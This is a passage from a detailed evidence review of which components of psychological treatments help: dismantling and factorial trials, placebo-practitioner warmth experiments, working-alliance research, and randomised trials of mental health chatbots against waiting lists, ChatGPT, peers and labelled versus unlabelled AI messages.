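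The same method works for a chatbot. Fitzsimmons-Craft, Rackoff and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of Chatbot Components to Facilitate Mental Health Services Use*, tested one designed to persuade people with eating disorders to seek treatment. According to the trial's registration, *Treatment Uptake Chatbot for Eating Disorders*, participants came from an online screening run by the National Eating Disorders Association, and each received one of 16 combinations of four components. The components were education, motivational interviewing (a conversation meant to draw out a person's own reasons for change), personalised recommendations of services, and repeated check-ins with reminders. The prototype in *Development and usability testing of a chatbot* followed decision trees, so its designers could remove a scripted part without changing the wording of the rest. With a language model that writes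 each reply afresh, removing one component may also change the wording of the others.

The 205 participants were more likely to report using mental health services if the chatbot checked in repeatedly. No other component had a significant effect on service use. The researchers also measured how important people thought it was to change their concerns about eating, shape and weight, and how ready they felt to do so. Both declined over the 14 weeks, but less in people who received the check-ins.

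People who received motivational interviewing found the chatbot more helpful than those who did not, but their attitudes to change declined more. The component is meant to strengthen motivation and may have weakened it, yet it would have looked beneficial if judged only by users' ratings. Attitudes to change are not the illness itself, though, and motivational interviewing had no significant effect on service use.

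Personalised recommendations also made the chatbot seem more helpful, and people who received them without any other component had the most favourable trend in attitudes. The trend is uncertain because only about 13 people received each combination of components. Even for main effects, a sample of 205 people can reliably detect only differences of about 0.39 or larger, so finding no effect of education is weak evidence that education does nothing.

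### Estimating components that nobody randomised

Researchers can also estimate the effects of components from trials that compared whole packages. For example, one online course might teach activation and beat a waiting list by 3 points, while another teaches activation and relaxation and beats a waiting list by 2. If the two trials were alike in every other way, adding relaxation reduced the benefit by 1 point. Component network meta-analysis extends this reasoning to many trials at once. It treats the effect of each package as the sum of the effects of its components, and estimates the component effects that best fit all the trials together. The central assumption, called additivity, is that a component changes the outcome by the same amount whatever it is added to, as Pompoli, Furukawa and colleagues (2018) state in *Dismantling cognitive-behaviour therapy for panic disorder*.

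In *Dismantling, optimising, and personalising internet cognitive behavioural therapy for depression*, Furukawa, Suganuma and colleagues (2021) applied the method to 76 trials of online therapy, dividing the treatments and control conditions into 17 components. They estimated that adding activation lowered PHQ-9 scores by 1.8 points and that adding relaxation raised them by 1.2, with a 95 per cent credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) from 0.2 to 2.3 for relaxation. Pompoli and colleagues had also linked muscle relaxation with fewer recoveries from panic disorder.

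Relaxation could conceivably do harm, since learning to calm down may work against facing what one fears or becoming more active, and people who already feel flat may find it unpleasant. But the trials in the network randomised people to whole packages, rather than to otherwise identical courses with or without relaxation, so the packages that included it could also differ from the others in other ways. Relaxation appeared in 48 per cent of the programmes that offered neither human encouragement nor guidance from a therapist, but in only 20 per cent of those that offered both. The model partly accounted for support by recording each kind as present or absent, but the apparent harm from relaxation could still partly reflect poor support. Randomising relaxation itself would have balanced such differences on average, including any that went unrecorded.

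The analysis also depended on published descriptions of each programme, which seldom specified what the relaxation exercises were, so five minutes of slow breathing and several weeks of muscle-relaxation training could count as the same component. A test found strong evidence that the comparisons in the network were inconsistent with one another, although the researchers traced this to one comparison that they thought had little influence on the results for the components.

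A further weakness is that the network analysis assumes the effects of components add together. It found no benefit from cognitive restructuring, while RESiLIENT found that restructuring helped when taught alone. Of the 74 treatment groups in the network that learned restructuring, 72 also learned a behavioural skill such as activation or problem solving. The network could therefore show little more than what restructuring adds to other skills, and in RESiLIENT it added nothing to activation at six weeks. The network's estimate may be about right for restructuring taught with those skills but wrong for restructuring taught alone.

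IMPROVE-2 provides the randomised comparison for relaxation that the network lacks, and it found no sign of harm. The published estimate for relaxation was within 0.1 points of zero at the end of treatment. At six months it favoured relaxation by 0.18 points, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 0.61 points in its favour to 0.25 against. Even if these figures have to be doubled, the six-month result is hard to reconcile with lasting harm of 1.2 points, although a smaller harm remains possible. Furukawa and colleagues left relaxation out of RESiLIENT because of the earlier evidence against it, and had begun recruiting before the results of IMPROVE-2 appeared.

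## The practitioner's warmth and the working alliance

Every participant in IMPROVE-2 received written feedback from a therapist, so the trial could not show how much that support helped. Measuring this requires an experiment that varies how a helper behaves towards people but keeps the treatment the same. *Components of placebo effect* (Kaptchuk, Kelley and colleagues, 2008) reports one in which the treatment, acupuncture with dummy needles, had no active technique. Each needle's shaft retracted into its handle, so the needle seemed to pierce the skin but did not.

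The 262 participants had irritable bowel syndrome (IBS), which causes recurrent abdominal pain with diarrhoea, constipation or both. The researchers randomly assigned them to a waiting list, to dummy acupuncture from a neutral practitioner, or to dummy acupuncture from a warm one. The same four acupuncturists gave both versions of the treatment after 20 hours of training, and each treated patient had six sessions over three weeks.

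In the neutral condition, the practitioner's first conversation with the patient lasted less than five minutes. The practitioner claimed to have read the patient's questionnaire and to know what to do, and said the study's rules forbade conversation. In the warm condition, the first visit lasted 45 minutes. The practitioner asked about the symptoms, how they affected the patient's relationships and way of life, and what the patient thought had caused them. The script told the practitioner to be friendly, repeat the patient's own words, express sympathy for how hard IBS is to live with, pause in thought for 20 seconds, and mention having treated the condition with good results. Practitioners could not use relaxation, education or cognitive techniques, which might have helped in their own right. Two assistants rated 102 randomly chosen videotapes and found that 97 per cent of the sessions followed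 the script.

| Outcome after three weeks | Waiting list | Neutral practitioner | Warm practitioner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported adequate relief | 28% | 44% | 62% |
| Reported moderate or substantial improvement | 3% | 20% | 37% |
| Average rating of change (1 to 7, where 4 is no change) | 3.8 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| Average fall in symptom severity (scale of 0 to 500) | 30 | 42 | 82 |
| Average gain in quality of life (scale of 0 to 100) | 3.6 | 4.1 | 9.3 |

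The warm group did better than the neutral group on every measure, by about half a standard deviation on the rating of change and on symptom severity. The advantage lasted. At three weeks, the researchers switched half of the treated patients to real needles without their knowing. Among those who stayed on dummy needles, 61 per cent of the warm group still reported adequate relief at six weeks.

Kaptchuk and colleagues conclude that the relationship was the strongest component of the placebo effect. But the share of patients reporting adequate relief was 16 percentage points higher with neutral treatment than with waiting, and warmth added another 18 points, so the two contributed about equally. The conclusion depends mainly on the results for symptom severity and quality of life, where neutral treatment was not significantly better than waiting.

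The trial also showed that researchers can randomise a relationship, contrary to what Chambless and Crits-Christoph had written in 2006.

### What else differed besides warmth

"Warmth" is a loose name for what the warm group received, which also included about 40 more minutes of attention, a chance for patients to tell their story and a confident promise of success. The article *When Your Doctor "Gets It" and "Gets You"* points out that the warm practitioners also displayed competence, for example by mentioning their experience. Any of these differences could have produced the benefit, and Kaptchuk and colleagues left the task of separating them to later studies.

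Belief in the treatment is another possible explanation. After three weeks, 84 per cent of the warm group and 76 per cent of the neutral group thought that their needles were real, a difference that could easily be due to chance. By six weeks, the figure was still 84 per cent in the warm group but had fallen to 56 per cent in the neutral group. Warmth may have sustained this belief, or patients who felt better may have inferred that the needles were real.

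The neutral condition was also colder than an ordinary appointment, since few clinicians refuse to talk. Part of the difference may therefore reflect patients' disappointment with a silent practitioner rather than any benefit from warmth. Nobody received warmth without needles, so the trial provides no estimate of the effect of sympathetic conversation alone.

A later factorial trial held some of these things constant. In *Practice, practitioner, or placebo?*, White, Bishop and colleagues (2011) treated 221 people with painful arthritis who were waiting for a new hip or knee. They independently varied the treatment (real acupuncture, dummy needles or a disconnected electrical stimulator), the style of the consultation (empathic or businesslike) and which of three practitioners gave it. Appointments lasted 30 minutes in both styles.

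Patients rated the empathic consultations as clearly more empathic, so the two styles differed as intended. But pain fell slightly more after businesslike consultations, by 25 per cent against 21 per cent. The difference was 3 millimetres on a 100-millimetre pain scale, with a confidence interval from 8.2 in favour of the businesslike style to 2.2 in favour of the empathic one. This interval is compatible with, at most, a very small benefit from empathy.

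Interviews with 27 of the patients suggest a reason. Those with businesslike practitioners said the practitioners were only following the study's rules, and still felt that the staff cared about them. The one patient who complained had forgotten that some practitioners would be deliberately curt. So a manipulation check can find a difference in behaviour even when patients do not interpret that behaviour as intended. Kaptchuk's neutral practitioners also said the study was the reason for their silence, but their patients did not know that others were being treated more warmly.

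Other differences between the two trials could explain their conflicting results. Kaptchuk's patients may have improved because their practitioners gave them extra time and promised success, which White's empathic practitioners did not do. Bowel symptoms may also respond more to a practitioner's manner than a worn-out joint does.

In both trials, it mattered which practitioner a patient saw. Ablon, Jacobson and colleagues (2009), in *Patient and Practitioner Influences on the Placebo Effect in Irritable Bowel Syndrome*, went back to the videotapes and personality tests from Kaptchuk's trial. The practitioner had twice as large an effect on outcomes as the patient's assigned group, although all the practitioners worked from the same scripts. In White's trial, patients of the most successful practitioner reported 10.9 millimetres less pain than patients of the least successful. White and colleagues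 had assigned patients to practitioners at random, so the difference is unlikely to be due to some practitioners having easier patients. Interviewees called the successful practitioner "Doctor" and described him with respect, while they spoke of a colleague with affection. His authority may have helped, but this is a guess, because there were only three practitioners and they differed in many ways.

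A chatbot trial avoids this problem in one sense, because every user can talk to the same model. But a trial of one model is like a trial with a single practitioner, so its result may not hold for the next model, even with the same instructions.

Extraverted, agreeable and open-minded patients responded better to the dummy needles, but only if their practitioner was warm. When Ablon and colleagues analysed all these traits together, only extraversion still predicted the response. A warm manner may do little for people who would rather just have the treatment.

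### How questionnaires measure the alliance

Most psychotherapy studies measure the relationship, usually as the working alliance, rather than randomising it, and test whether patients who report a better alliance also do better. A typical questionnaire covers goals, tasks and the bond. Patients rate how much they agree with statements such as "My therapist and I respect each other", or report whether they and the therapist agree on which problems most need work.

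*The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2018) combined 295 samples totalling more than 30,000 patients and found a correlation of 0.278 between alliance and outcome (confidence interval 0.256 to 0.299). A patient whose alliance score is one standard deviation above average can therefore expect an outcome about 0.28 standard deviations better than average. Alliance scores can account for about 8 per cent of the variation in outcomes, which is the square of the correlation.

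The correlation was similar in cognitive, psychodynamic and other therapies. It also remained when observers, rather than clients, rated the alliance (0.22), so it can't come entirely from clients who give high ratings on every form. But the studies used 39 different questionnaires, and the best-established ones share less than half of their variance, so two studies of "the alliance" may be measuring noticeably different things.

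Flückiger and colleagues convert the correlation to d = 0.58. Comparing this with the advantage of 0.48 that Bell and colleagues cite for an entire active treatment over a placebo is misleading, because the 0.48 comes from randomised trials and estimates the treatment's effect. Nobody randomised patients to a good or a bad alliance, so the 0.58 may include much that the alliance did not cause.

### Three explanations for one correlation

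A good alliance may cause improvement. A client who trusts the therapist may talk more openly, or may dare to try a frightening exercise.

Improvement may instead cause a good alliance, since people tend to think well of a therapist whose treatment is working. That would explain why the correlation is 0.30 when researchers measure the alliance near the end of therapy and 0.22 when they measure it in the first five sessions. But Flückiger and colleagues note that any two things tend to correlate more strongly when measured close together in time. Measuring the alliance early doesn't fully solve the problem, because patients often improve most in the first weeks, and some will already feel better by the fifth session.

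A third possibility is that some clients are likely both to form a good alliance and to recover. A trusting person with a supportive family may find most therapists easy to like and may recover with almost any help. In *Therapeutic alliance during trauma focused treatment in adolescent and young adult patients*, a study of 39 young people with post-traumatic stress disorder, symptoms fell faster in those who reported a better alliance, a result that fits all three explanations.

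Researchers can test for confounders by adjusting for them. Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Alliance–Outcome Association Adjusted for Patient Characteristics and Treatment Processes*, gathered 60 samples in which researchers had measured patients' characteristics at intake, aspects of the treatment such as the therapist's competence, or both. The alliance–outcome correlations stayed between 0.23 and 0.31 with or without the adjustments. This makes it less likely that differences such as initial severity explain the whole correlation, but researchers can only adjust for what they have measured, and they may not have measured trust or a supportive family.

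According to the review *Psychotherapy Works*, therapists who, on average, build better alliances with their clients also have somewhat better results. Differences in how trusting their clients are can't easily explain this, because most therapists with a large caseload will see both trusting and suspicious clients. However, therapists who are good at forming alliances may also have other skills that improve results.

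### Following clients from session to session

Cause comes before effect, so researchers have also measured the alliance and symptoms repeatedly to see which changes first. Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring (2026), in *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder*, did this during a nine-week online course in Sweden. They averaged the weekly scores of 86 participants over three phases of the course and estimated how well the scores in one phase predicted those in the next. Leaving out a constant, the result for symptoms was:

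later symptoms = 0.98 × earlier symptoms − 0.11 × earlier alliance

Suppose two participants were equally anxious in the first three weeks, but one scored ten points higher on the alliance questionnaire. The equation predicts that the higher scorer will be 1.1 points less anxious than the other in the next phase, on a scale from 0 to 68. An alliance score one standard deviation higher went with symptoms only 0.07 standard deviations lower. Earlier symptoms did not predict the later alliance. *The Relationship Between Working Alliance and Symptom Improvement in Cognitive Therapy* also found that, among patients with post-traumatic stress disorder, symptoms after the first and third sessions did not predict how patients rated the alliance two sessions later.

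These results count against the idea that the alliance is merely a by-product of feeling better, but they do not rule out a confounder. If trusting people form good alliances and also improve steadily from week to week, their alliance scores will predict their later symptoms even if the alliance has no effect. Hlynsson and colleagues also say that the link they found (p = 0.037) would not remain significant after correction for the number of tests.

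A better method compares clients with themselves. Suppose one client usually rates the alliance at 6 out of 7 and another usually rates it at 4. This variation between clients may reflect lasting differences in trust, severity or how people fill in forms. If the second client gives a 5 one week, the extra point is variation within a client. Researchers can subtract each client's average from their scores and test whether an unusually good week for the alliance comes before an unusually large drop in symptoms. Anything about a client that stays the same throughout treatment can't explain the result.

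Flückiger and colleagues' 2018 review lists five studies in which changes in a patient's alliance were associated with later changes in symptoms. In one of them, Falkenström, Ekeblad and Holmqvist found that when the alliance improved in one session, depression tended to have improved by the next. Hlynsson and colleagues add that earlier research found that the alliance and symptoms influence each other, so a good alliance and early relief may be mutually reinforcing.

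*The therapeutic alliance in cognitive-behavioral therapy for obsessive-compulsive disorder*, a systematic review, reports that early studies using simple correlations linked a good alliance to better outcomes. The recent studies that measured both alliance and symptoms most often found no influence of one on the other. In three studies, the alliance seemed to help only because patients with a good alliance did more of their exposure exercises. If that is right, the relationship helps by getting people to use the technique, and it is a mistake to ask which of the two produces the improvement.

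*Whose alliance shapes whose appraisal?*, a study of Filipino clients and therapists, suggests that the link between alliance and outcome may also depend on who does the rating. When clients felt a better alliance than usual, they later rated their sessions more highly, but their therapists did not judge them to be less ill. When therapists felt a better alliance than usual, they later judged the client to be less ill, but the client did not report being less ill. Neither person's alliance scores predicted overall improvement. Some of the link may therefore arise because a person in a good mood answers both questionnaires more favourably.

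Comparing clients with themselves also does not remove confounders that change from week to week. A client who makes a new friend may feel warmer towards the therapist that week and less depressed the next. The alliance plausibly has some effect, but probably a much smaller one than a correlation of 0.28 suggests. Measuring that effect properly would require trials that deliberately change the alliance.

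### When the therapist is software

Users of some chatbots give them alliance scores close to those that patients give human therapists. The Swedish trial was unusually well designed to test what produces such scores, because it randomised both who wrote the weekly feedback and who participants were told had written it. Some participants received feedback from a human and others from a language model, and a psychologist approved all the model's drafts unchanged. Half of each group were told the true source and half were told it was the other one.

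Neither the actual source of the feedback nor the source participants were told had a detectable effect on the alliance. Participants told that an AI wrote their feedback rated the alliance 0.65 points lower than those told that a human did, with a confidence interval from 2.86 lower to 1.57 higher. But many were unsure whether to believe what they were told. On a final scale from 0 (certainly an AI) to 100 (certainly a human), those told it was a human averaged 46.5 and those told it was an AI averaged 26.5. A more convincing deception might have had a larger effect.

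The trial also shows why a good alliance score is weak evidence that the bond causes the improvement. A fifth group took the same course with no feedback from anyone and did slightly better, by about one point on the anxiety scale. It should have done clearly worse if the relationship with the writer of the feedback were responsible for much of the improvement. A moderate benefit from feedback remains possible, because the confidence interval extends to a benefit of 4.7 points, or 0.42 standard deviations, and fewer than half of the group without feedback completed the final questionnaire. But anyone who looked only at the groups with feedback would have seen alliance scores rise over the course as anxiety fell, and might have concluded that the alliance reduced the anxiety.

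Some of the questions are also ambiguous when the therapist is software. One user may agree with "I believe my therapist is genuinely concerned for my welfare" because she thinks the chatbot has feelings. Another may think it has none but agree because it writes the way a concerned person would, and a third may have in mind the company that built it. Someone who finds the question absurd may choose the middle of the scale. "My therapist and I respect each other" is harder still to interpret, since it covers respect in both directions. If people with the same experience answer differently depending on whether they are rating a person or a program, equal scores do not show that the two alliances are equally strong.

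Questions about goals and tasks apply to chatbots more easily. A user can judge whether a chatbot's suggestions help her reach her goals without deciding whether it cares about her. *Like a Therapist, But Not* (Aghakhani and Rezapour, 2026) used language models to label 5,126 Reddit posts about AI and emotional support. Positive feelings about the AI were associated mainly with agreement on tasks and goals. An emotional bond by itself was only weakly associated with these feelings, and often appeared in posts that also described dependence or harm.

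This is only a correlation among people who chose to post, and most of them did not mention a bond. The link with tasks is also partly circular, because a user who writes that a chatbot helps her cope is already saying something positive about it. Still, a small trial of therapy for depression, *The working alliance in a randomized controlled trial*, found a similar pattern with human therapists. Among patients treated face to face, agreement on tasks halfway through treatment correlated with lower depression at the end (−0.52), while the correlation for the bond was weaker (−0.21) and not significant. A single total score would hide such a difference, because two chatbots could get the same total, one because its users feel close to it and the other because its users find its exercises worth doing.

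## Therapy chatbots compared with a waiting list, an ordinary chatbot and a person

A good alliance score can't show whether users would have done as well without the chatbot or with a different one. Researchers have compared therapy chatbots with a waiting list, an ordinary chatbot and a person, and each comparison rules out different explanations.

### Therabot and the waiting list

Researchers at Dartmouth College developed the chatbot Therabot by training a language model on mental health dialogues curated by experts. *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) tested it with 210 American adults who had symptoms of depression or generalised anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder. The trial randomly assigned 106 people to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. For four weeks, the app prompted its users every day to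 chat, and for another four they could use it without prompts. Those who used it sent an average of 260 messages.

*GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, an independent review from National Elf Service, reports that depression scores on the PHQ-9 fell by 6.1 points after four weeks among Therabot users and by 2.6 points among people on the waiting list. After eight weeks, the falls were 7.9 and 4.2 points. At four weeks, Therabot users also did better than the waiting list on anxiety (d = 0.84, confidence interval 0.38 to 1.30) and weight concerns (d = 0.82, 0.26 to 1.37).

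Therabot's developers often give a more impressive figure, an average 51 per cent reduction in depressive symptoms, as reported in Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026). But this figure describes only the users. By the eighth week, people on the waiting list had improved about half as much, so 3.7 points of the users' 7.9-point improvement can be attributed to Therabot.

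Those 3.7 points need not come from Therabot's therapeutic techniques. Its users also described their troubles, received sympathetic replies at any hour and had a new treatment they could hope would work. The daily prompts asked how they were feeling, which may help people notice what makes them feel worse. The trial's registration, in Veeva's *Chatbot for depression, anxiety and eating disorders*, states that both groups filled in questionnaires every four weeks, so the questionnaires can't explain the difference. But only the Therabot group interacted with an app daily. In RESiLIENT, people who only answered a weekly questionnaire and received encouraging emails did better than the waiting group by about a third of a standard deviation.

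Expectation is a particular problem because the participants knew which group they were in. Researchers can blind patients in a drug trial, meaning that patients don't know whether they are taking the drug or a dummy pill, but they can't blind people to being on a waiting list. Locher, Gaab and Blease (2018), in *When a Placebo Is Not a Placebo*, add that waiting for treatment may discourage people from helping themselves. Perhaps this happened in RESiLIENT. Someone who expects to get Therabot in two months, for example, might put off seeing a doctor.

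Other explanations are less convincing. The researchers planned similar contact with both groups, so extra staff attention probably explains little. About 27 per cent of participants were already receiving other treatment, but random assignment should have spread them fairly evenly between the groups.

Staff supervised Therabot during the trial, checking its replies after it had sent them. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as one giving medical advice. Users sent roughly 26,000 messages, so these interventions were probably too rare to explain much of the average improvement. They may still have prevented serious harm to a few people, and the trial can't show how safe Therabot would be without supervision.

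Users gave Therabot an average alliance score of 3.59, which Heinz and colleagues consider similar to scores in outpatient psychotherapy. People on the waiting list had no chatbot to rate, so the trial doesn't show whether users would have given an ordinary chatbot the same score. If they would have, Therabot's training in therapy was not the reason for its score.

The first randomised trial of a mental health chatbot had a somewhat stricter comparison, because both groups received something, although only the chatbot replied to the students. College students either used Woebot, which taught techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy, for two weeks or received only information. According to the review *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, depression fell more among Woebot's users (d of about 0.44), while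 anxiety did not differ significantly between the groups. Heinz and colleagues want future trials of Therabot to include an active control as well.

### A therapy chatbot and ChatGPT

An ordinary chatbot is a demanding active control because, like a therapy chatbot, it replies to users and offers suggestions. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT with ChatMind, an app based on solution-focused therapy. In this therapy, the client describes a problem and what they hope for, and the therapist helps them find a solution or a small step towards one. The 147 participants were English-speaking adults who were not receiving psychiatric treatment.

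For three weeks, 44 people were supposed to have three ChatMind sessions a week, and 60 were supposed to talk to ChatGPT equally often, for at least ten minutes at a time. The ChatGPT group was told to talk about whatever was bothering them, as if to an AI therapist. The other 43 people received no treatment, but everyone got access to ChatMind afterwards, so they were in effect on a waiting list.

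The table gives the differences in standard deviations, with 95 per cent confidence intervals. Positive numbers favour the first group named in each column.

| Outcome | ChatMind against no treatment | ChatGPT against no treatment | ChatMind against ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression (PHQ-9) | 0.47 (0.11 to 0.84) | 0.44 (0.06 to 0.82) | 0.03 (−0.39 to 0.46) |
| Depression and impairment (ODSIS) | 0.25 (−0.15 to 0.66) | 0.12 (−0.26 to 0.50) | 0.13 (−0.25 to 0.51) |
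| Anxiety | 0.37 (−0.08 to 0.83) | 0.27 (−0.16 to 0.70) | 0.11 (−0.32 to 0.54) |
| Wellbeing | 0.12 (−0.26 to 0.51) | 0.20 (−0.17 to 0.56) | −0.07 (−0.44 to 0.29) |

Both chatbots did significantly better than no treatment on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire, ChatMind by 2.7 points and ChatGPT by 2.5. Both differences are below the smallest that patients would consider important, which Kuta and colleagues put at about 3.3 points. Neither chatbot had a significant benefit on the ODSIS, a second depression questionnaire that also covers how far depression interferes with daily life.

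If the trial had compared ChatMind only with no treatment, its result could easily have been mistaken for evidence that solution-focused therapy works when a chatbot delivers it. The comparison with ChatGPT shows that much or all of the benefit may come from something both chatbots offer, such as a chance to talk about one's problems, or from hopes that any chatbot would raise.

But the trial was far too small to show that the two are equally good. Kuta and colleagues had calculated that 16 people per group would be enough to detect an effect of d = 1.24, which is a very large difference between two treatments. They recruited more than that, but judging by the width of the PHQ-9 confidence interval, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 or more between the chatbots. If ChatMind were better by 0.24, the difference Cuijpers and colleagues consider worthwhile, the trial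 would have had only about a one in five chance of detecting it. The interval is compatible with ChatMind being about twice as good as ChatGPT, or the reverse.

Many people also dropped out. According to the paper's text, 92 people completed the final survey, but its table of participants lists only 71 who did not drop out. Kuta and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy.

People were also less likely to complete all nine sessions with ChatMind (39 per cent) than with ChatGPT (62 per cent), perhaps because ChatMind required a promotional code and had a more rigid format. If each ChatMind session helped more, having fewer sessions could have cancelled out the advantage. Among those who completed the programme, depression fell slightly more with ChatGPT. This does not rule out that possibility, because people who persisted with a rigid app may differ from those who persisted with a flexible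 one. The researchers did not record how long anyone spent talking to the chatbots.

If a user complains about a difficult boss, ChatGPT will probably give some advice and may well suggest a small step to try tomorrow, so it is also not a version of ChatMind with the therapy removed. To find out how much the treatments differed, researchers would have to compare the replies, for example by counting how often each chatbot asked about goals or proposed a next step.

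Two likely sources of bias favoured ChatMind, so they cannot easily explain why it did not do better. Participants knew which app they were using, so those with the therapy app may have expected more from it. Kuta had also worked for the company that owns ChatMind and helped to develop the app.

Trials of human therapy show a similar pattern. Locher and colleagues report that therapies have a smaller advantage over control treatments when the controls match them in the number and length of sessions, the therapist's training and the freedom to discuss one's problems. Chatbots are easier to match than therapists, and researchers could even give both versions the same name and interface so that users would not know which one they had.

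### A supportive chatbot and a fellow student

*Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (University of British Columbia, 2026) describes a trial that compared a chatbot with another person. Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues at the university randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities for two weeks. One group texted a randomly chosen fellow student, another chatted with a supportive chatbot called Sam, and the third wrote a single sentence about their day. The researchers had instructed Sam to listen, validate feelings and show care without judging. Sam could also remember earlier conversations, so it might bring up a barbecue that a student had mentioned three days before.

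Loneliness fell by around 9 per cent among students who texted a peer and by around 2 per cent in each of the other groups, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Only the students who texted a peer became significantly less lonely than those who kept a journal. But students who chatted with the chatbot, Sam, reported less negative mood than the journal group. If the trial had not measured loneliness two weeks later, Sam might have looked about as good as a human partner.

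Comparing Sam with a journal is more informative than comparing it with a waiting list would be. Writing one sentence takes far less effort than exchanging eight to ten messages, yet it did no less for loneliness. Sam could still have a modest effect that the trial missed. If the three groups were about equal in size, a simple comparison between two of them could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, although adjusting for each student's initial loneliness would make smaller differences detectable. The average student was also not very lonely at the start, as Petrova (2026) notes in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, which left less room for improvement.

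A lack of sympathetic replies is unlikely to explain why Sam did worse than a peer. The researchers had a language model rate about 2,000 daily conversations, and it rated Sam as more empathetic and engaged than the human partners. But the students expressed less empathy towards Sam than other students expressed towards each other. Li suggests that people need to give support as well as receive it, and that this "may be the missing ingredient with AI companions".

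The trial did not test this suggestion, because the researchers randomised which partner each student had, not the student's opportunities to give support. Human partners differed from Sam in many other ways. They were going through the same upheaval, could invite each other to a party or a study group, and might become friends. They had also met briefly in the laboratory before they began texting. A third of them exchanged contact details. The loneliness questionnaire asks about lacking companionship, so a student who had just made a friend might score lower regardless of who had comforted whom.

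The friendship could even have caused the difference in empathy. Students who liked their partner would probably be kinder to them and also feel less lonely, even if the kindness did not reduce loneliness. Sam, whose job was to support the students, may also have given them less to sympathise with.

Researchers could test the suggestion by giving every student a human partner and randomising which of the two talks about their problems and which listens and offers support. If giving support reduces loneliness, then loneliness should fall mainly among the listeners. Students who only received support should do about as poorly as those who talked to Sam.

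After the two weeks, the chat rooms stayed open for another week. Li told Hepburn in *Who Reduces Loneliness Better — an AI Chatbot or a Peer?* that 33 per cent of the human pairs kept chatting, compared with 14 per cent of those with Sam and 3 per cent of those with the journal. The researchers stress that they found no sign that Sam made anyone lonelier. But a student who chatted with Sam instead of texting a classmate would have missed a benefit. More isolated people may not have a classmate to text.

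### The words and the name on the message

Students also knew that Sam was a chatbot, which might have made its sympathy less comforting. Researchers can test the effect of a belief by changing it and keeping everything else the same. Locher and colleagues describe an experiment in which two groups did the same online writing exercise. The researchers told one group that writing would improve their mood in the long run, and the other that mood merely influenced how people did the exercise. Only the first group had a lasting fall in negative feelings. All the participants were healthy, so the result may not apply to people in treatment.

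*AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) applied this idea to supportive messages. Participants received a message written by either an AI or a human without special training. Regardless of who had actually written it, the researchers told some participants that the author was an AI and others that it was a human. People felt more heard by the AI's messages, but less heard if they believed that an AI had written them. USC Marshall's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Can Help People Feel Heard* quotes Wakslak as saying that the two effects were similar in size and essentially cancelled out.

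Comparing only correctly labelled messages would have hidden the effects of both the wording and the label. Suppose a human's message, labelled as human, scores 5 for how heard it makes people feel. If the AI's wording adds half a point and the AI label takes half a point away, the AI's message also scores 5 when labelled as AI. Researchers who tested only these two cases would conclude that it makes no difference who writes the message. With the labels swapped, the AI's message scores 5.5 and the human's 4.5, which shows that both the wording and the label matter.

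Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, ran nine studies with 6,282 people in which an AI wrote every reply and only the label, AI or human, varied. These studies can isolate the effect of the label but can't show whether an AI writes better replies than a person. In the first study, participants described a recent emotional experience, waited 60 seconds, and then read a reply that they believed came from an AI or another participant. They rated it as more empathic if they thought a person had written it (d = 0.34). Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated this study with a different language model and found a difference of 0.47 among 272 people.

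The label mattered most for replies that expressed shared feeling or care. Zhao likewise found clear differences in how much people thought the writer shared their feelings and cared about them, but not in how well they felt understood. An AI label may weaken "my heart aches for you" more than an accurate summary of the problem, because readers can check the summary against their own situation, while whether the writer feels sad for them depends on who the writer is.

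Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, used a longer exchange to test the effects of who wrote a partner's answers and whether the partner was labelled human or AI. For 15 minutes, participants took turns with the partner answering increasingly personal questions. The partner's answers came from a fixed set written in advance by either human students or a language model, and the same answers were used under both labels. When the partner was labelled human, participants felt closer to the AI than to the students, apparently because the AI disclosed more about itself. Participants felt less close to a partner labelled AI, but they still felt some closeness.

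The label's effect in this experiment may be partly due to how odd the AI's answers were. The researchers had told the language model to invent students and answer as them. People who know that an AI is writing may find it hard to warm to its invented life, even if they would welcome sympathy from a chatbot that did not pretend to be a student. The answers were also fixed, so neither kind of partner could respond to what the participant had just said.

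All three teams measured how people felt about a message or a brief exchange, but the effect of a label may fade over time. In the nine-week Swedish trial of feedback on an online course, the stated source of the feedback had no detectable effect on the alliance, although many participants doubted what they had been told. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* cites an experiment in which people benefited from opening up in a 25-minute conversation whether they believed their partner was an AI or a human.

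Some of the advantage of a human partner in Li's trial may have come from knowing that a real person was there. Researchers could estimate how much by having students text a partner for two weeks and varying whether they were told it was a person or a chatbot, regardless of which it was. But half of the students would be misled about their partner, and some would spend the two weeks confiding in a chatbot they believed was a classmate.

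## Chatbots with empathy, structure or memory removed

Replacing Sam with a fellow student changed almost everything about the conversation partner. To test whether one behaviour matters, researchers can instead run a dismantling trial, which removes only that behaviour from the chatbot.

Bickmore, Gruber and Picard (2005) reported an early trial of this kind in *Establishing the computer–patient working alliance in automated health behavior change interventions*. The chatbot, an animated exercise adviser called Laura, followed a script, and users chose their replies from menus. For a month, 33 people used a version that made small talk and jokes, expressed sympathy, called them by their first name and seemed to stand closer. Another 27 used a version without these behaviours, and 31 recorded their exercise on web forms without Laura.

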